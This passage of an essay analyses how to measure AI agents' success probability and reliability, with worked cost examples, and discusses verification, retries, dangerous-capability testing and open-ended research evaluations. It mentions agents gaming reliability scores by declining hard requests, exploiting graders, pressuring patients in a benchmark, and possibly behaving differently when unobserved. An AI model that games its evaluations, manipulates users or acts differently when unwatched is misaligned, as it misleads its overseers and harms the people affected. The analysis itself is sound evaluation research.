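The most important objection for the future is that reliability needs no separate attention, because sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for an agent that never fails. They compare it to a classifier that makes no errors, which can't make more errors about one group of people than about another. But they reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably stay so, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. While agents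 still fail, those with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

However, the objection gains force well before an agent's success rate reaches 100%, because a very accurate agent has little room to be inconsistent. If an agent's average success rate is m, two runs of the same task disagree at most 2m(1 − m) of the time. That limit is 45% for an agent that averages 66%, 18% at 90%, and 2% at 99%.

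Knowing which runs will fail also saves less money as the agent becomes more reliable. A hotel that knew in advance which bookings the agent would get wrong could give them to a clerk, saving at most (1 − p) × $405 per run on average, or $40.50 at 90% and $4.05 at 99%. For work like the hotel's, the pattern of failures hardly matters once the agent reaches 99%. But if each failure costs $1 million, even an agent at 99.9% loses $1,000 per run on average, so knowing where it fails is worth a lot.

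It is uncertain how soon agents will reach that point. Accuracy and reliability rose together in the Princeton tests, which favors the objection, but the reliability score partly reflects accuracy. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes Narayanan's idea that the outside world slows this kind of progress. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to test them in real conditions to find failures to learn from. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. The argument is stronger for cars than for bookings, because a hotel can find many of the failures in trial runs.

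Even if more capable agents are more reliable, a company still has to find out whether its own agent succeeds 90% or 99% of the time. A better model raises the odds of a good result, but the company needs a numerical value for p to use the formula.

### Other objections

A success probability applies to one agent in one scaffold on one mix of tasks, so a hotel's figure is of little use to an insurer. Capability scores depend just as much on the scaffold and the choice of items, and the reader usually cannot adjust them. But a reader can use a published score without collecting any data, whereas a small hotel with 40 booking changes a month would need more than seven months to collect 299 requests. Sellers of agents could reduce the data buyers need to collect by publishing success rates for each kind of request, which buyers could then weight by their own mix.

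**Severity.** Agents with the same p can do very different amounts of damage when they fail. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, but one sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents. The break-even formula can account for this if L is each agent's own average loss per failure. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and makes $50 mistakes is worth $87.50 a run, while one that succeeds 98% of the time and makes $2,000 mistakes is worth $53.

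Test runs can only measure the rate of losses that are common enough to estimate. If a job is worth $100, a $1 million disaster once in 10,000 runs costs as much on average as the job is worth, and it would take about 30,000 clean runs to show that the disaster is rarer than that. For rare disasters, it is better to limit what the agent can do, for example by capping refunds or withholding permission to delete records, than to rely on a measured rate.

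Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. One way is to have the agent decline difficult work. An agent that succeeds on 95% of 70 easy requests and 30% of 30 hard ones has an overall success rate of 75.5%. If it declines all the hard ones, the developer can advertise a 95% success rate on the requests it attempts.

Attempting only the easy requests can be legitimate. With the hotel's figures, attempting all 100 requests unattended loses $2,750, while attempting only the 70 easy ones earns $4,900, provided the agent hands over the others promptly. The advertised 95% misleads only a buyer who thinks it covers every request. Evaluators can prevent that by publishing both the share of requests the agent attempts and its success rate on those. Other forms of gaming, such as exploiting the grader or training on the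 test tasks, affect capability scores at least as badly as they affect success probabilities.

**Wrong goals.** An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user doesn't want, as Rabanser and colleagues also point out. A good pass rule catches some of these cases. For example, the χ-Bench agents that reworded an offer until a patient agreed would fail under a rule that forbade pressure. But a pass rule can't cover everything, and no number of successes in a test can rule out that an agent will behave differently when it has more power or thinks nobody is looking. This is the hardest of these objections to answer. A high success probability is necessary for unattended work, but treating it as sufficient could lead a company to release an agent too early.

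### When one success is enough

Some work is worth doing even if the agent nearly always fails. If a sound check costs k per attempt, and the agent can try again until something passes, a verified success costs on average

(c + k) / p

With c = $5 and k = $20, an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt needs an average of 100 attempts, or $2,500, for each success. That is far too much for a booking change but cheap for a new drug or the solution to a famous problem. Lewis makes the same contrast between autopilots, where only the last fraction of a percent of reliability counts, and scientific breakthroughs, where any success could be transformative.

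Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where a low success rate can still be useful. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026), agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The best agent solved nine of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Its 2.5% success rate on the Erdős problems would disqualify any customer-service agent, but it produced nine new theorems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 for each of the 353 problems, that comes to less than $12,000 per solution.

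Much larger results followed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems solved within a few months, either by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Failed attempts use computing time but don't invalidate a correct proof. If the proof is in Lean, a person mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

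Retrying is much riskier when the checker is imperfect. If the agent can't solve a problem and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is 1% after one attempt and 63% after 100. To someone who sees only the accepted answer, the higher pass@k looks like progress, even though the extra attempts only created more opportunities for a checking error.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) develops a way to control this. One AI system proposes an answer, and a second scores it and gives feedback. The first can then revise its answer for a limited number of rounds. The company releases the first answer whose score passes a threshold and sends the remaining questions to a human expert. Cho and Sun prove that a lower threshold or more rounds can't reduce the share of answers released, but can raise or lower the error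 rate among them, so the company can't tell from the scores alone whether a release rule is safe.

They solve this by having experts grade a sample of the answers that each rule would release, then approving only rules whose error rate is demonstrably below the company's limit. For one rule and a 5% limit, 59 graded answers without an error would be enough at 95% confidence. Testing many rules at once requires more graded answers, because one of the rules might pass by luck.

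Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports. As the expert grades accumulated, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% on average, with errors in about 1.2% of them. Simpler rules that accepted answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. A person still had to review about three-quarters of the questions, but the company would have a known limit on errors in the answers it released without review.

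The cost of checking can therefore determine which work to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the share of tasks that an agent can do for less than a person's wage from the share whose results people can afford to verify. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify most need a high success probability, because nobody will catch the failures. Their success probability is also the hardest to measure, since measuring it requires the same verification.

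Occasional success also matters when assessing dangerous abilities. A criminal who uses an agent to break into computer systems can let it try repeatedly and will know when it has worked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, so a 99% failure rate is not reassuring. Even a test with no successes offers little reassurance, because 300 failed runs show only that the chance per run is probably below 1%. If the true chance is 0.1%, a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

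The evaluator should give the agent good tools, a generous budget and many attempts, and see whether it ever succeeds. A single-run success rate is more informative when a harmful act is expensive to attempt, easy to detect, or hard for the person attempting it to check.

Developers face a similar choice when they train agents. Rabanser and colleagues note that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration agents need to discover new strategies. For example, an agent that always takes the safest route would suit the hotel but might never find a new proof.

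### Verifiable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) argues that there is "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If this is right, capability scores increasingly misrepresent what agents can do, because benchmark builders mostly choose tasks that a program can check.

Their main evidence comes from the "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). For each of two unpublished AI papers, the researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

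The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas but dismissed them based on tiny or artificial datasets. They used less than half of their model budget and finished with hours to spare. They would have scored high on a benchmark of the engineering stages, even though neither project produced anything publishable.

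The agents also checked their work by sending drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Retrying against a check works only if some attempts are good enough to pass, but neither agent changed its approach much after the first day.

Two papers are little evidence about a success rate, because two failures in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success probability up to 78%. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models have since replaced both models they tested. Still, the scores and detailed reviews show that neither paper was close to succeeding.

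In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) got a similar result by another method. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

People who put more weight on capability trends have several answers, the most direct being that AI has already begun to do original work. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that everyone should take AI progress seriously (*Import AI 477*). He thinks AI is beginning to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. The mathematical results support this, since no one could have written down the steps to the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. They also fit the argument of Kapoor and colleagues,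 because a proof is easy to check once somebody has it. This suggests that the main obstacle for agents is work in which nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, rather than a general lack of creativity.

A second answer is that agents that can do verifiable work may be enough to speed up AI research, and so to produce agents that can do the rest. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical article, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned METR's report, and the estimate is based on benchmark scores, the measure in dispute.

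*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the essay accompanying the shadow evaluations, accepts that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid and will continue, particularly in making AI systems more efficient. It counters with Amdahl's law, which limits how much a faster part can speed up the whole. If agents do half of a project 100 times as fast and people do the other half at the old speed, the project finishes only about twice as fast. If agents do 95% of it, the project finishes about 17 times as fast. The overall speedup depends on how much of research remains open-ended, which neither side has measured.

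The line between the two kinds of work is also less sharp than "chasm" suggests. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks, each scored by a hidden test. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed only 29.7% of the gap between the starting system and the best possible score. On tasks about the first stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. So agents can struggle with research even when a program does the grading. But the best possible score can be as demanding as zero error, which may be impossible to achieve, so 29.7% doesn't mean that the model failed at 70% of the work.

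There is therefore fairly good evidence of a gap, but only weak evidence that it is growing. The shadow evaluations cover a single period, and in METR's tests, agents got better at designing AI evaluations over a year. Lewis's argument about scales also applies, since a ten-point gain on a coding benchmark and a rise from 1 to 2 in a reviewer's score have no common unit. If researchers repeated the shadow evaluations with new papers and a fixed standard for acceptance, they could track the share of accepted papers over time as a success probability. Kirgis and colleagues plan further rounds with newer models.

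### Choosing a measure for each decision

For deciding whether to hand over work, success probability is the better target. It isn't the best measure for every purpose:

| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Which agents to test first | Capability scores, used as a ranking |
| Whether an agent may act unattended | Success probability on the company's own tasks, compared with the break-even rate |
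| Whether to keep checking its work | Success probability, with the cost and accuracy of the check |
| Whether to search for proofs or other results with a sound check | Cost per verified success |
| Whether a model could help someone do serious harm | Any success in many well-equipped attempts |
| How quickly AI is improving | Capability scores for direction, repeated tests of whole tasks for what the improvement is worth |

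A company that compares p with the break-even rate should use the lower end of the confidence interval, particularly if L is large. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs has a measured rate of 90%, but the 95% interval starts at about 78%, below the hotel's threshold of 81%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval starts at about 82%, just above the threshold.

Whether success probability is a useful target depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists task traits that matter for delegation, including how much effort it takes to check the result, whether the effects can be undone, and how subjective success is. A booking change has a clear right answer and is usually reversible, so a company can use the success rate over a few hundred runs to decide whether to automate it. Choosing a research question has no agreed answer, and its value may take years to appear. A success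 rate for that kind of work would mostly reflect the graders' preferences, so for now a company should have an expert judge each result.
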